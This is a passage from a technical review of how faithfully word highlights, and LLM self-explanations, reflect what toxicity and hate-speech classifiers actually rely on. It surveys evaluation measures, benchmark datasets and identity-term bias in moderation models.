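*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, by contrast, that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. Both views may be right, because an explanation such as "the post compares people to a disease" could help someone guess how the model will treat similar posts, even if removing the quoted word would not change the verdict on this post.

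Researchers also disagree about whether removing the quoted words is a fair test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models can observe their own workings, but also considers removal tests unsuitable for checking their explanations of their own answers. Language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the missing word. Merely asking for an explanation can also make a model less accurate. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) points out that a post may be toxic for several reasons, each sufficient by itself. In that case, a model may quote only "pathetic" and still reach the same verdict without it, which makes the quotation incomplete but not false.

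These objections are reasons to improve the test rather than abandon it. A program can compare the effect of removing the quoted words with the effect of removing the same number of other words. Removing the other words shows how sensitive the model is to gaps in general. Another check builds on the prompts in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), which ask a model to list the words behind its answer and then to alter those words just enough to change its answer. Submitting the altered text in a new conversation shows whether the answer does change.

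*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses leave-one-out to find the most influential word in each training text, then trains a language model to name that word. At best, such a model learns to imitate leave-one-out, including its failure on redundant insults.

A platform that has the model's probability score can check any quotation by removing all the quoted words together and running the model once more to see how far the score falls. If the score hardly changes, the quotation may still direct a reviewer to a relevant passage, but the screen shouldn't present it as the reason for the flag.

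### Newer methods, and how to compare them fairly

Most chatbots and many policy-following models are decoder-only, meaning they process each token using only the tokens before it. Researchers have adapted the older techniques to these models, often by combining two or more.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* proposes MACS, a method that needs little computation and uses only attention weights. In each layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives to a word, computes 0.8 times that weight plus 0.2, and multiplies the results across the layers. Steady attention therefore counts for more than a single peak: a word with weights of 0.5 in three layers gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22, while one with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.07. On 350 reading questions for Llama-3.1-8B, MACS scored 0.60 for locating the answer in the passage, against 0.57 for AttnLRP, which needs more computation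 and traces the output backwards through the network. Attention rollout, an older method that multiplies whole tables of weights, scored 0.15, barely above the 0.11 of random scores. These figures measure how well a method finds the correct answer, which is not necessarily what the model used.

AtMan, which alters the attention to a token and measures the effect, scored 0.32 and also did poorly when the researchers removed the words it ranked highest. Blocking attention was among the best ways to mask a word in BERT and RoBERTa, but these results suggest builders should test it again before using it in a decoder-only model.

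Pramanik and colleagues' HETA combines three calculations: it traces attention through the layers, measures how the gradient itself changes (which helps where the gradient is zero), and masks each token to see how the output shifts. This requires extra gradient calculations as well as masking runs. They tested it on texts that joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. HETA put more of its weight on the relevant passage than nine other methods did, and integrated gradients and attention rollout were among the worst. The size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret because its reported results run from 4.25 to 5.10, although the paper's definition does not allow a result above 1.

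There is a more general problem with such comparisons, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, explain and correct. Two popular measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, treat a word's attribution score as a probability. For Soft-NS, the program keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in 80% of random trials and blanks it in the rest. It then calculates

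(D₀ − D) / D₀

where D₀ is the change in the model's output when every word is blank and D is the change in the trial. A negative result counts as 0. A high value means that the words kept were enough to preserve the output. Soft-NC does the reverse and tends to remove the words with high scores.

A method can do well on Soft-NS just by giving every word a high score. If one method scores four words 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them the squares of those scores (0.64, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16), both rank the words identically. But the first keeps 60% of the text on average and the second only 38%, so the first will probably preserve the output better even though it identifies the important words no better.

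Huang and Chan remove this advantage by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target π. This leaves the ranking unchanged. With π at 0.38, the first method's scores would be squared (α = 2), making them identical to the second's. They repeat the comparison for many values of π, because one method may be best at finding a few decisive words and another at finding all the relevant ones.

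They also introduce Grad-ELLM, which weights each token's attention by the gradient. On Llama and Mistral models, it performed strongly on the corrected Soft-NC, but no method dominated on the corrected Soft-NS. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected measures, so part of HETA's reported faithfulness advantage could come from differences in how much text each method kept.

Even with the correction, each random trial replaces whole words with zero vectors, which disturbed BERT far more than MASK tokens did. But the principle also applies to ordinary highlights. A fair comparison has each method mark the same number of words, because a highlight that covers half the post will almost always seem to explain more than one that covers three words.

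## How can one tell whether a highlight shows what the classifier used?

### Removing the marked words, or keeping nothing else

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most common measures of faithfulness in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how far the classifier score falls when a program removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the program keeps only those words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

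sufficiency = f(x) − f(highlighted words only)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low value means the highlighted words are sufficient.

Take the ten-word comment "Honestly, what a pathetic, disgusting answer from the town council", with the two insults highlighted. The scores are invented:

| Text that the classifier receives | Classifier score | Fall |
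|---|---|---|
| all ten words | 0.94 | |
| without "pathetic" and "disgusting" | 0.10 | 0.84 (comprehensiveness) |
| only "pathetic" and "disgusting" | 0.91 | 0.03 (sufficiency) |
| without two random words, "honestly" and "town" | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The 0.84 is informative only when compared with the last row, because masking any words at all can distort some classifiers' scores. A single random pair may happen to include an insult, so a program should average over many pairs. Twenty random pairs plus the other three runs would take about a second at the 40 milliseconds per run that Delaunay measured. That is fast enough for a platform to check every post in the queue, and it could show no highlight where the marked words do no better than random ones.

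A highlight can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the comment still scores 0.88 without "pathetic", and "pathetic" alone scores 0.90. A highlight on only that word has a good sufficiency of 0.04 but a poor comprehensiveness of 0.06, because it shows one of two reasons for the flag. A highlight on "animal" in "You are an animal" has the opposite result, because removing the word undoes the flag but the word alone would not cause one.

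### A contest with 1,000 passes each

Hase and colleagues used both measures to compare eight ways of choosing words. They trained BERT on six datasets and allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. They averaged the results over highlight sizes from 5% to 50% of the text.

Some of the methods search directly for a good highlight. Random search draws highlights at random, computes the measure for each, and keeps the best. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues designed, runs ten searches side by side. Each starts from a random highlight, tries small changes, and keeps a change only if the measure improves.

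The table compares four of the methods on SNLI's sentence pairs and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The values are in points, or hundredths of the classifier's score. A negative sufficiency means the classifier became more confident when it received only the marked words.

| Method | Sufficiency, SNLI | Sufficiency, BoolQ | Comprehensiveness, SNLI | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ |
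|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 2.2 | 82.2 | 52.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | −0.6 | 87.4 | 55.8 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | −1.2 | 88.0 | 72.8 |

Only parallel local search consistently beat random search. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, although it did better on comprehensiveness in 7 of 10.

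LIME's result is less bad than it sounds, because random search chooses its highlight using the same measure that later scores it. Random search tries hundreds of highlights and keeps the best one, while LIME uses its runs to estimate a number for each word. The searches also produce a separate highlight for each measure and each size, whereas a moderator sees only one. Still, the comparison shows that, by these measures, much better highlights exist than the ones LIME finds with the same computation.

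When Hase and colleagues trained the classifier on masked texts, random search lost up to 24 points of comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency on SNLI worsened by 17 points. They attribute this to the way an ordinary classifier's confidence can jump towards 0 or 1 on texts with gaps, which are unlike the texts it was trained on, so a search easily finds a removal with a large effect. They warn against preferring ordinary training just because it gives better-looking scores.

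### Is 0.25 a good score?

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give another reason not to compare such scores between classifiers. They found eleven studies that make this comparison, including the one by Hase and colleagues.

One of their examples uses two very simple classifiers, which add up a weight for each of four words. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one classifier and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. Both give the full text a score of 1.0, and in both cases the weights are the correct attribution scores. A program then removes the words one after another, starting with the heaviest, and averages the total fall after each step:

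(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

(0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

The two explanations are equally faithful, but the second gets a better score because that classifier relies mostly on one word.

Redundant words have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues describe a classifier that adds 0.7 if either of two words is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. Removing the words in the best possible order scores only 0.60. If the classifier instead requires both words of each pair, the best order scores 0.925. A moderation classifier that treats "pathetic" and "disgusting" as interchangeable would therefore look harder to explain than one that requires "you" and "animal" together.

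With real language models on the same dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues correct for this by calculating

(score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

If the lowest possible score is 0.05, a score of 0.25 is rescaled to 0.80 when the highest possible score is 0.30, but to only 0.27 when the highest is 0.80. Finding the exact lowest and highest scores means trying every order of removing the words, and ten words have 3.6 million orders. For longer texts, the program builds the orders step by step and keeps only the few most promising ones.

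The correction changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It can't change which method does best on one text with one classifier, because it rescales all the methods' scores alike. So Hase and colleagues' comparison of methods is more reliable than their comparison of ordinary and masked training, although averages over many texts could still change.

Testers must also choose whether the model's attention may change when a word is removed. Huang and Chan test language models both ways, letting the model recompute its attention for the altered text or freezing the attention at its original values. With frozen attention, the change in output comes mainly from the content of the missing words. Recomputing seems to suit moderation better, since a classifier that received the shorter post would compute its attention afresh.

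### Planting an answer

These measures are partly circular because they remove words to grade methods that also work by removing words. If a classifier makes errors on texts with missing words, those errors affect both the highlight and the grade. For example, when Pham and colleagues compared replacing words with likely ones to simply deleting them, each method scored better on the test that removed words in the same way.

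One way to tell is to train a classifier when you know in advance which cues it will use. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) by planting shortcuts, simple cues that give away the label, in the training data. Classifiers also learn shortcuts from real data. For example, some film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of the review if it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10".

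Bastings and colleagues took copies of real texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the tokens. They used three shortcuts:

- A single token, #0 or #1, decides the label.
- The token decides the label only if another special token also appears in the text.
- Both tokens appear, and their order decides the label.

They added these copies to the original training data, which made it 20% larger, and trained a classifier on the mixture. On new texts with the planted tokens, it was right at least 99.7% of the time. A classifier trained only on the original data was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The first classifier must therefore have used the planted tokens, and a faithful method should rank them at the top.

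One of the three datasets contained Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows the average share of planted tokens that each method ranked in the top one or two places. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes a text word by word. "Gradient size" is the length of a token's gradient, not multiplied by the token's vector. For integrated gradients, the table uses the best baseline for each network.

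| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: with second token | BERT: order | LSTM: single token | LSTM: with second token | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 1,000 masked versions | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

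Gradient size was nearly perfect for BERT and poor for the LSTM, while integrated gradients showed the opposite pattern, so a platform can't rely on someone else's results to choose a method. It would have to plant shortcuts in its own training data and repeat the test. Even if gradient size performed best, it might not suit moderators, because it is never negative and so can't distinguish a word that raised the score from one that lowered it.

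How words were masked also mattered. LIME usually did better when Bastings and colleagues replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the MASK token, and deleting words was worse on average. They suspect this is because the unknown-word token appeared in their classifiers' training on the task, while the MASK token did not. This weakens the case for using MASK tokens with a classifier that wasn't trained with masking.

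The test did not include leave-one-out, and each figure comes from a single trained network. Planted tokens are also cruder than most real cues because they decide the label by themselves. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. A method that misses a planted token is unlikely to find anything subtler, but one that finds it could still miss a cue that works only together with sarcasm or a quotation.

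### Retraining without the marked words

Another way around this problem is to remove the marked words from the whole dataset and train a new classifier. Because the new classifier is trained on text with gaps, a loss of accuracy should mean that the missing words carried information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed this test for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

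They blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in every picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the pictures being unlike those the network had trained on, rather than from the lost information. After retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients and two other common gradient methods lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less.

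Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text, where redundancy was again a problem. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful method might mark "great", but a classifier retrained without that word can use "liked" and stay accurate. The method would then fail the test even though it had correctly marked a word the original classifier used. Their recursive version masks the top 10% of words, retrains the classifier, and uses it to compute new attribution scores before masking the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should get the highest score and be masked next.

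They tested four methods on eight datasets with an LSTM and RoBERTa. A score of 0 means a method does no better than masking random words, and 100 means that accuracy drops at once to the level of a fully masked text. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 35 on long film reviews, the best result there, but −28 on one set of questions about short stories, where the plain gradient scored 34. With the LSTM, attention weights scored 37 on sentence pairs and integrated gradients −14, but on short film reviews attention weights scored 16 and integrated gradients 38.

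No method was best throughout, which agrees with the results from planted shortcuts. Masking the top-ranked 10% or 20% of the words tended to cause the largest loss of accuracy, and the rankings became noisier further down. This is encouraging for moderators, because a highlight that marks only a few words uses the more dependable part of the ranking.

Retraining evaluates a method on a series of new classifiers, so it can't establish whether a highlight is faithful to the classifier that flagged a post. The pattern of masked words can also reveal the correct label. If a program masks "bad" in negative reviews, where the word supports the correct label, but leaves it in positive ones, the new classifier can learn that "bad" is a sign of a positive review. Madsen and colleagues think this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

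A highlight that correctly exposes a fault in the classifier could also score poorly on this test. Suppose a highlight correctly marks "Muslims" as the word behind most of a classifier's flags. A classifier retrained without that word may detect the abusive posts by their insults and be just as accurate, so the highlight would seem uninformative, at least in the first round.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that a method can also score better on the test without becoming more faithful. Blurring the maps of important pixels before the test improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring adds no information about the network. The likely reason is the shape of the blanked-out areas. In photographs of birds, blanking out half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while blanking out a random rectangle of the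 same size left it with 28%. Methods that mark whole phrases might likewise do better on text than methods that mark scattered words, but that alone would not show that the classifier used the phrases.

### When two highlights disagree

Different methods often mark different words in the same text. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important token and two others ranked it last. A developer could not tell clearly from these rankings whether the classifier had learned to react to actors' names.

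Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They applied six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, to an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic, and compared the eleven words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists.

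That figure overstates the problem for highlights. If two methods chose the same eleven words, but the second list moved the last word of the first to the top, no word would have the same position in both, yet a moderator would see identical highlights. The share of words in common, regardless of order, is more relevant. It was 0.61 for gradient and gradient times input, one of the better pairs. Two random selections would share around 0.25, because eleven words were about a quarter of an average sentence.

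Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. In 86% of the answers to a separate survey about how to resolve them, respondents either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For "pathetic" and "disgusting", leave-one-out gives two small numbers and Shapley values give two large ones, and both are correct because the methods measure different things. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful. Madsen and colleagues object to studies that judged attention weights by comparing them with gradients, because no one had established that the gradients were faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust how much methods disagree when they train a classifier.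 A classifier trained to increase agreement would give moderators more consistent highlights, but those highlights would still need to be tested for faithfulness.

A method's results can also vary with its settings and with the classifier's training run. On the toxicity comments, LIME put the single planted token first in 67% of cases when it used 100 masked versions of each text and in 98% when it used 1,000. Using 3,000 added little. When Madsen and colleagues repeated their test on hospital notes with five training runs of RoBERTa, gradient times input scored 9 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 32, so five runs were not enough to tell whether the method was worse than random or fairly faithful. When a platform retrains its classifier, some highlights will probably change even on posts whose scores stay the same.

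Someone can also deliberately build a classifier for which common methods produce misleading attributions.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution scores can be useless for predicting how a model reacts to a change in its input. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

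Suppose a bank scores loan applicants only on their income, and an applicant gets 0.70 where the baseline income gets 0.20. Any complete method must give income an attribution score of 0.50, the difference between the two scores. But the curve between and beyond those two points can have any shape, so earning slightly more could raise or lower the applicant's score, and the attribution score would be 0.50 either way. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any attribution score and any local behaviour, a sufficiently flexible type of model, such as a neural network, includes a model with both. Without further assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution score can't be sure of doing better than a guess about the local behaviour.

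A theorem about all possible models might not matter for the ones people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

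None of these experiments used text, and the proof assumes inputs that can take many values, whereas a word is usually either present or absent. Integrated gradients also found at least 95% of the planted tokens in the LSTM's toxicity comments, so a method the theorem covers can still work well in a particular case. But the basic problem also applies to words. The insults "pathetic" and "disgusting" had the same Shapley values as "animal" and "you", although removing one word removed the flag only in the second comment.

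Leave-one-out falls outside the theorem because its scores need not add up to a particular total. The theorem also does not rule out testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough runs with slightly altered inputs will reveal whether a model is sensitive to those changes. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A moderator who wants to know whether a post would lose its flag without the highlighted words needs only one extra run.

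## How reliable are highlights on hate and toxicity classifiers?

Readers usually agree on whether a film review is positive, but they agree much less often on whether a post is hateful and which words make it so. A plausibility test on such posts therefore depends on whose choice of words is treated as correct.

### Marks made by people

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built the first large collection of hate speech with highlighted words. They searched Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network, for posts containing terms from lists of abusive words, and kept 20,148. After a trial with 621 crowd workers, they hired 253. Three workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label was final. If that label was hateful or offensive, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified it. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, while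 the average post in the collection had 23.

In 919 posts, all three workers chose different classes. Agreement on the classes was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated 0.42 for the classes and 0.49 for the marked words. They also measured the overlap between two workers' marks by dividing the number of tokens both marked by the number at least one marked. The average was only 0.35. In one post, which attacked people who support immigration, one worker marked six words and another marked eight. Five were the same, so the overlap was 5/9, or 0.56. The second worker was the only one to mark "idiot" and the only one to call the post offensive rather than hateful.

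Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues trained a classifier on HateXplain that apparently got 597 of 1,922 test posts wrong. Two researchers with experience of hate speech reviewed these posts and considered the original label problematic in 335. For example, some posts labelled "normal" insulted a group. The classifier may therefore be better than its 69% accuracy suggests, but the researchers did not review the posts where it agreed with the label, and some of those labels are probably wrong too.

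Annotators agree more when they are better prepared. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual collection, annotators marked the posts again after extra guidance, which raised their agreement. In a Brazilian collection that Muscato and colleagues also used, two experts marked each comment, and their marks overlapped by 0.67. They had only two classes to choose from, which probably made their task easier.

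The other widely used collection comes from Toxic Spans, a 2021 competition. In *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) took comments from news sites that most raters had already judged toxic, and asked up to seven new raters to highlight the toxic parts. A character counted as toxic if most raters had highlighted it. The collection has 10,629 comments. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and above 0.55 on larger samples.

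In *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) counted 485 posts with no marked words among the 7,939 training posts. Raters were told to mark nothing if a post was not toxic or if all of it was toxic. A post could also end up with no marked words if raters chose different words and none got a majority. "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no marked words in the final data, although it seems toxic.

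### A word list comes close to the best systems

Both collections score highlights with F1, which combines the share of highlighted text that people also marked (precision, P) with the share of people's marks that the highlight covers (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Most teams in Toxic Spans trained a system directly on the raters' marks. Such a system predicts what people would highlight but doesn't explain a classifier's decisions. A few teams instead trained a classifier on whole posts and used an attribution method to find which words influenced its decisions.

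| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best system trained on marked words | 0.708 |
| Median of all teams | 0.676 |
| List of words that raters often marked | 0.650 |
| BERT classifier with Shapley values | 0.599 |
| Simpler classifier with LIME | 0.592 |
| LSTM classifier with attention weights | 0.501 |
| LSTM classifier with masking | 0.383 |
| Random characters | 0.122 |

The word list scored less than 0.06 below the winner and had higher precision. Most marks in the training posts cover a single word, and "stupid" and "idiot" each appear hundreds of times, so a system can do well without using context. Highlights that only repeat such a list add little for a moderator, who can easily spot "idiot" in a short comment.

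Masking's poor result is weak evidence against it because the Shapley values came from a much stronger classifier. However, masking also scored lower than attention weights on an LSTM. One possible reason is that many toxic posts contain several insults, so when a program masks one word, the others keep the toxicity score high. On posts without marked words, every system scored zero unless it highlighted nothing, so the results also depend on the cut-off each team chose. These figures do not measure faithfulness.

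On HateXplain, agreement between highlights and the words people marked has improved a good deal since 2020. The table shows attention-based highlights. "Trained on marks" means that training pushed the classifier's attention towards the marked words.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2020 | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
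| BERT trained on marks, 2020 | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Best F1 in Muscato and colleagues, 2026 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.406 | −0.033 |

The 2026 classifier learned from how many workers had marked each word, not just from whether a majority had. Its highlights are far more like human ones than the 2020 classifier's, and its confidence now stays high when it is given only the highlighted words. But removing those words lowers its score no more than it did for the 2020 classifier, and it is no more accurate. Someone who saw only the highlights would probably think the classifier had improved more than it has.

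### Twenty million Slovak comments

In *Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models*, Švec, Pikuliak and colleagues (2018) tested highlights on real moderation data. They used more than 20 million comments from a major Slovak news discussion platform, along with its moderators' past decisions to remove comments for insults, racism, profanity or spam. Their best classifier correctly labelled 79.4% of comments in a test set where half were inappropriate. To choose the highlights, they used the two-network design, in which one network selects words and the other classifies the comment from those words alone.

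The best versions highlighted 10–15% of the words with nearly 90% precision. In a comment of average length, that is four or five words, usually in short runs. A simpler gradient method was less precise and tended to pick isolated words.

The 90% figure comes from only 100 comments, in which the researchers had marked the inappropriate words themselves. They disregarded recall, reasoning that one bad passage is usually enough for a moderator to block a comment. This reasoning holds when the flag is correct, but a moderator who suspects a false positive has to read the rest of the comment, since the words that make it harmless may not be highlighted.

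The network that chose the highlights was also separate from the classifier that flagged the comments. Both were trained on the same data, but a highlight could mark a real insult that had little effect on the classifier's decision. Švec and colleagues expected highlights to speed up moderation considerably and wrote that a user study was under way. The paper contains no results from that study, so the 90% is evidence only that the highlights were plausible.

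### Narrow or widespread highlights?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about integrated gradients. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa on 20,000 news comments and explained its decisions with Shapley values and integrated gradients. Shapley values concentrated the credit on a few explicit insults, while integrated gradients spread it across more words. In one harmless comment, the words with the most credit included "away", "war" and "to".

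Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, found that on HateXplain, integrated gradients often focused on a narrow set of toxic keywords. They compared integrated gradients with their own method, which tracks how a language model's internal state changes from one token to the next. On average, the ten words ranked highest by integrated gradients included 60–62% of the reference words, compared with 64–65% for the new method. The reference words came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although two people checked a sample and broadly agreed with its rankings.

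The two results are compatible. Integrated gradients can spread credit more widely than Shapley values on one classifier and more narrowly than a third method on others. The tests with planted shortcuts had already shown that a method's behaviour depends on the network. The difference in the second paper is also small.

A narrow highlight may be more faithful than a broad one. When Joshi and colleagues masked the words that integrated gradients ranked highest, one language model's accuracy on HateXplain fell by 57%, compared with 44% for their own method. On another model, their method caused the larger drop, 45% compared with 35%.

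Dhara and Sheth compared examples by eye and did not measure faithfulness, so their results don't show which of the two methods explained RoBERTa correctly. The classifier was 94% accurate, compared with 92% for calling every comment harmless. It flagged 314 comments, 118 of them wrongly, and missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones.

### When the name of a group raises the score

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments that gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients assigned most of the first score to "gay". The highlight is correct, since replacing "gay" with "straight" nearly removes the score, and the fault lies in the classifier.

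Human marks don't necessarily prevent this fault. "Moslems" is one of the three content words that HateXplain's workers marked most often in hateful posts, and "white" is among the top three in offensive ones. A highlight on a group's name can therefore look right in an abusive post even though relying on that name causes false positives in other posts. Even so, when Mathew and colleagues trained BERT on these marks, it became somewhat better at telling harmless posts about a group from toxic posts that don't mention it.

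Liu and Avci corrected their classifier by penalising it during training whenever a word such as "gay" received credit:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ aᵢ²

The sum covers the attribution scores aᵢ of a list of identity terms, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, "I am gay" scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144, while accuracy on the original comments rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. Replacing all identity terms with one placeholder had lowered accuracy to 93.9%.

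Such training could in principle teach a classifier to hide its bias from the attribution method. Liu and Avci's classifier passed a separate check, because training made its scores for sentences that differed only in the group named much more alike. But *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising attention to identity terms reduced bias but made attention weights much worse at revealing the bias that remained. Integrated gradients also got worse at this after training with gradient-based penalties, while masking and the size of the gradient still worked well. If the method that produces the highlights also supplied the training penalty, an unmarked "gay" is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is fair, and the highlights may misrepresent what it relies on.

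Masking "gay" in a flagged post shows whether the classifier would still flag the post without that word. A program can test whether the word is enough to trigger the flag by keeping it and changing the rest of the sentence. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures both for words that refer to women and Muslims, using a language model to write the replacement text. Sufficiency matters more for false positives, because a word that is enough by itself to trigger a flag will also trigger it in harmless posts.

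### When there is no offensive word to mark

One hateful post in HateXplain blames refugees for "sucking up all the oxygen" while citizens are ignored. GPT-4.1 listed "refugees", "fault", "sucking", "oxygen" and "citizens" as its most important words. None of them is offensive by itself, so a reviewer who saw only those words might not realize the post is hateful.

If this post gets a low score, the missing highlight accurately reflects the classifier's failure to detect the hatred. Dhara and Sheth describe many of the comments their classifier missed as indirect or rhetorical, and the credit assigned to words in those comments was weak and scattered.

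If the classifier does flag the post, it may have reacted only to "refugees". A highlight on that word would then accurately show that the classifier made the right decision for a bad reason. A program can check for this by having the classifier score a harmless sentence such as "Refugees opened a bakery on our street". But a better classifier might recognise the accusation from several words together, and a highlight on "refugees" alone would misrepresent how it made the decision. The interaction scores from SPEX or ProxySPEX could help tell these cases apart.

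No attribution method can fully solve this problem, because a program can't highlight words that aren't in the comment. A sarcastic comment, for example, may be hateful only because of the article above it. HateXplain probably understates the difficulty, because Mathew and colleagues found its posts by searching for abusive words. Good scores on it are weak evidence that highlights will be reliable on posts without such words.

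### When someone quotes or reclaims an insult

Mathew and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a racial slur, one that many Black Americans use among themselves, to express love for their friends. If a classifier flags the sentence and masking the slur removes the flag, a highlight on the slur correctly shows which word triggered the flag, but the classifier has ignored the affectionate context.

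Dhara and Sheth show a similar false positive, a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". In 2016, Clinton called many of Donald Trump's supporters "deplorables", and some of them adopted the word. The comment turns the insult back on her, but the classifier labeled it toxic.

A wrong highlight is especially hard to notice with hate speech classifiers, because a slur always looks like a sufficient reason for a flag. Earlier research found that these classifiers tend to give higher scores to posts in African American English. Suppose a classifier flags a friendly post mainly for its dialect and punctuation, but the screen highlights a slur in it. The reviewer will blame the slur and miss the bias against the dialect. Scoring the post again without the slur would reveal the error, because the post would still be flagged.

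### Adding up the highlights

A highlight on "gay" or "white" may look unremarkable in a single abusive post, but averages over many posts can show that the word raises scores wherever it appears. Liu and Avci averaged each word's attribution scores across a test set of 31,866 comments. The average was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual" and 0.071 for "queer", compared with −0.002 for the whole vocabulary.

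Averaging a word's importance over all posts still mixes insults with harmless uses. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) looked only at tweets that a BERT classifier had got wrong. They left out known hate terms and ranked the other tokens by their importance across these tweets. Full stops, "you", "@" and "the" ranked near the top. They then traced each error to the training tweets that had influenced it most and highlighted the important tokens there, which added "white", "trash" and the exclamation mark to the list.

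To check these suspects, they masked each one in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the classifier changed its answer.

| Masked token | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| white | 33.3% |
| you | 13.6% |
| the | 12.7% |
| @ | 10.5% |
| ! | 7.6% |
| trash | 5.0% |
| a random token | 1.8% |

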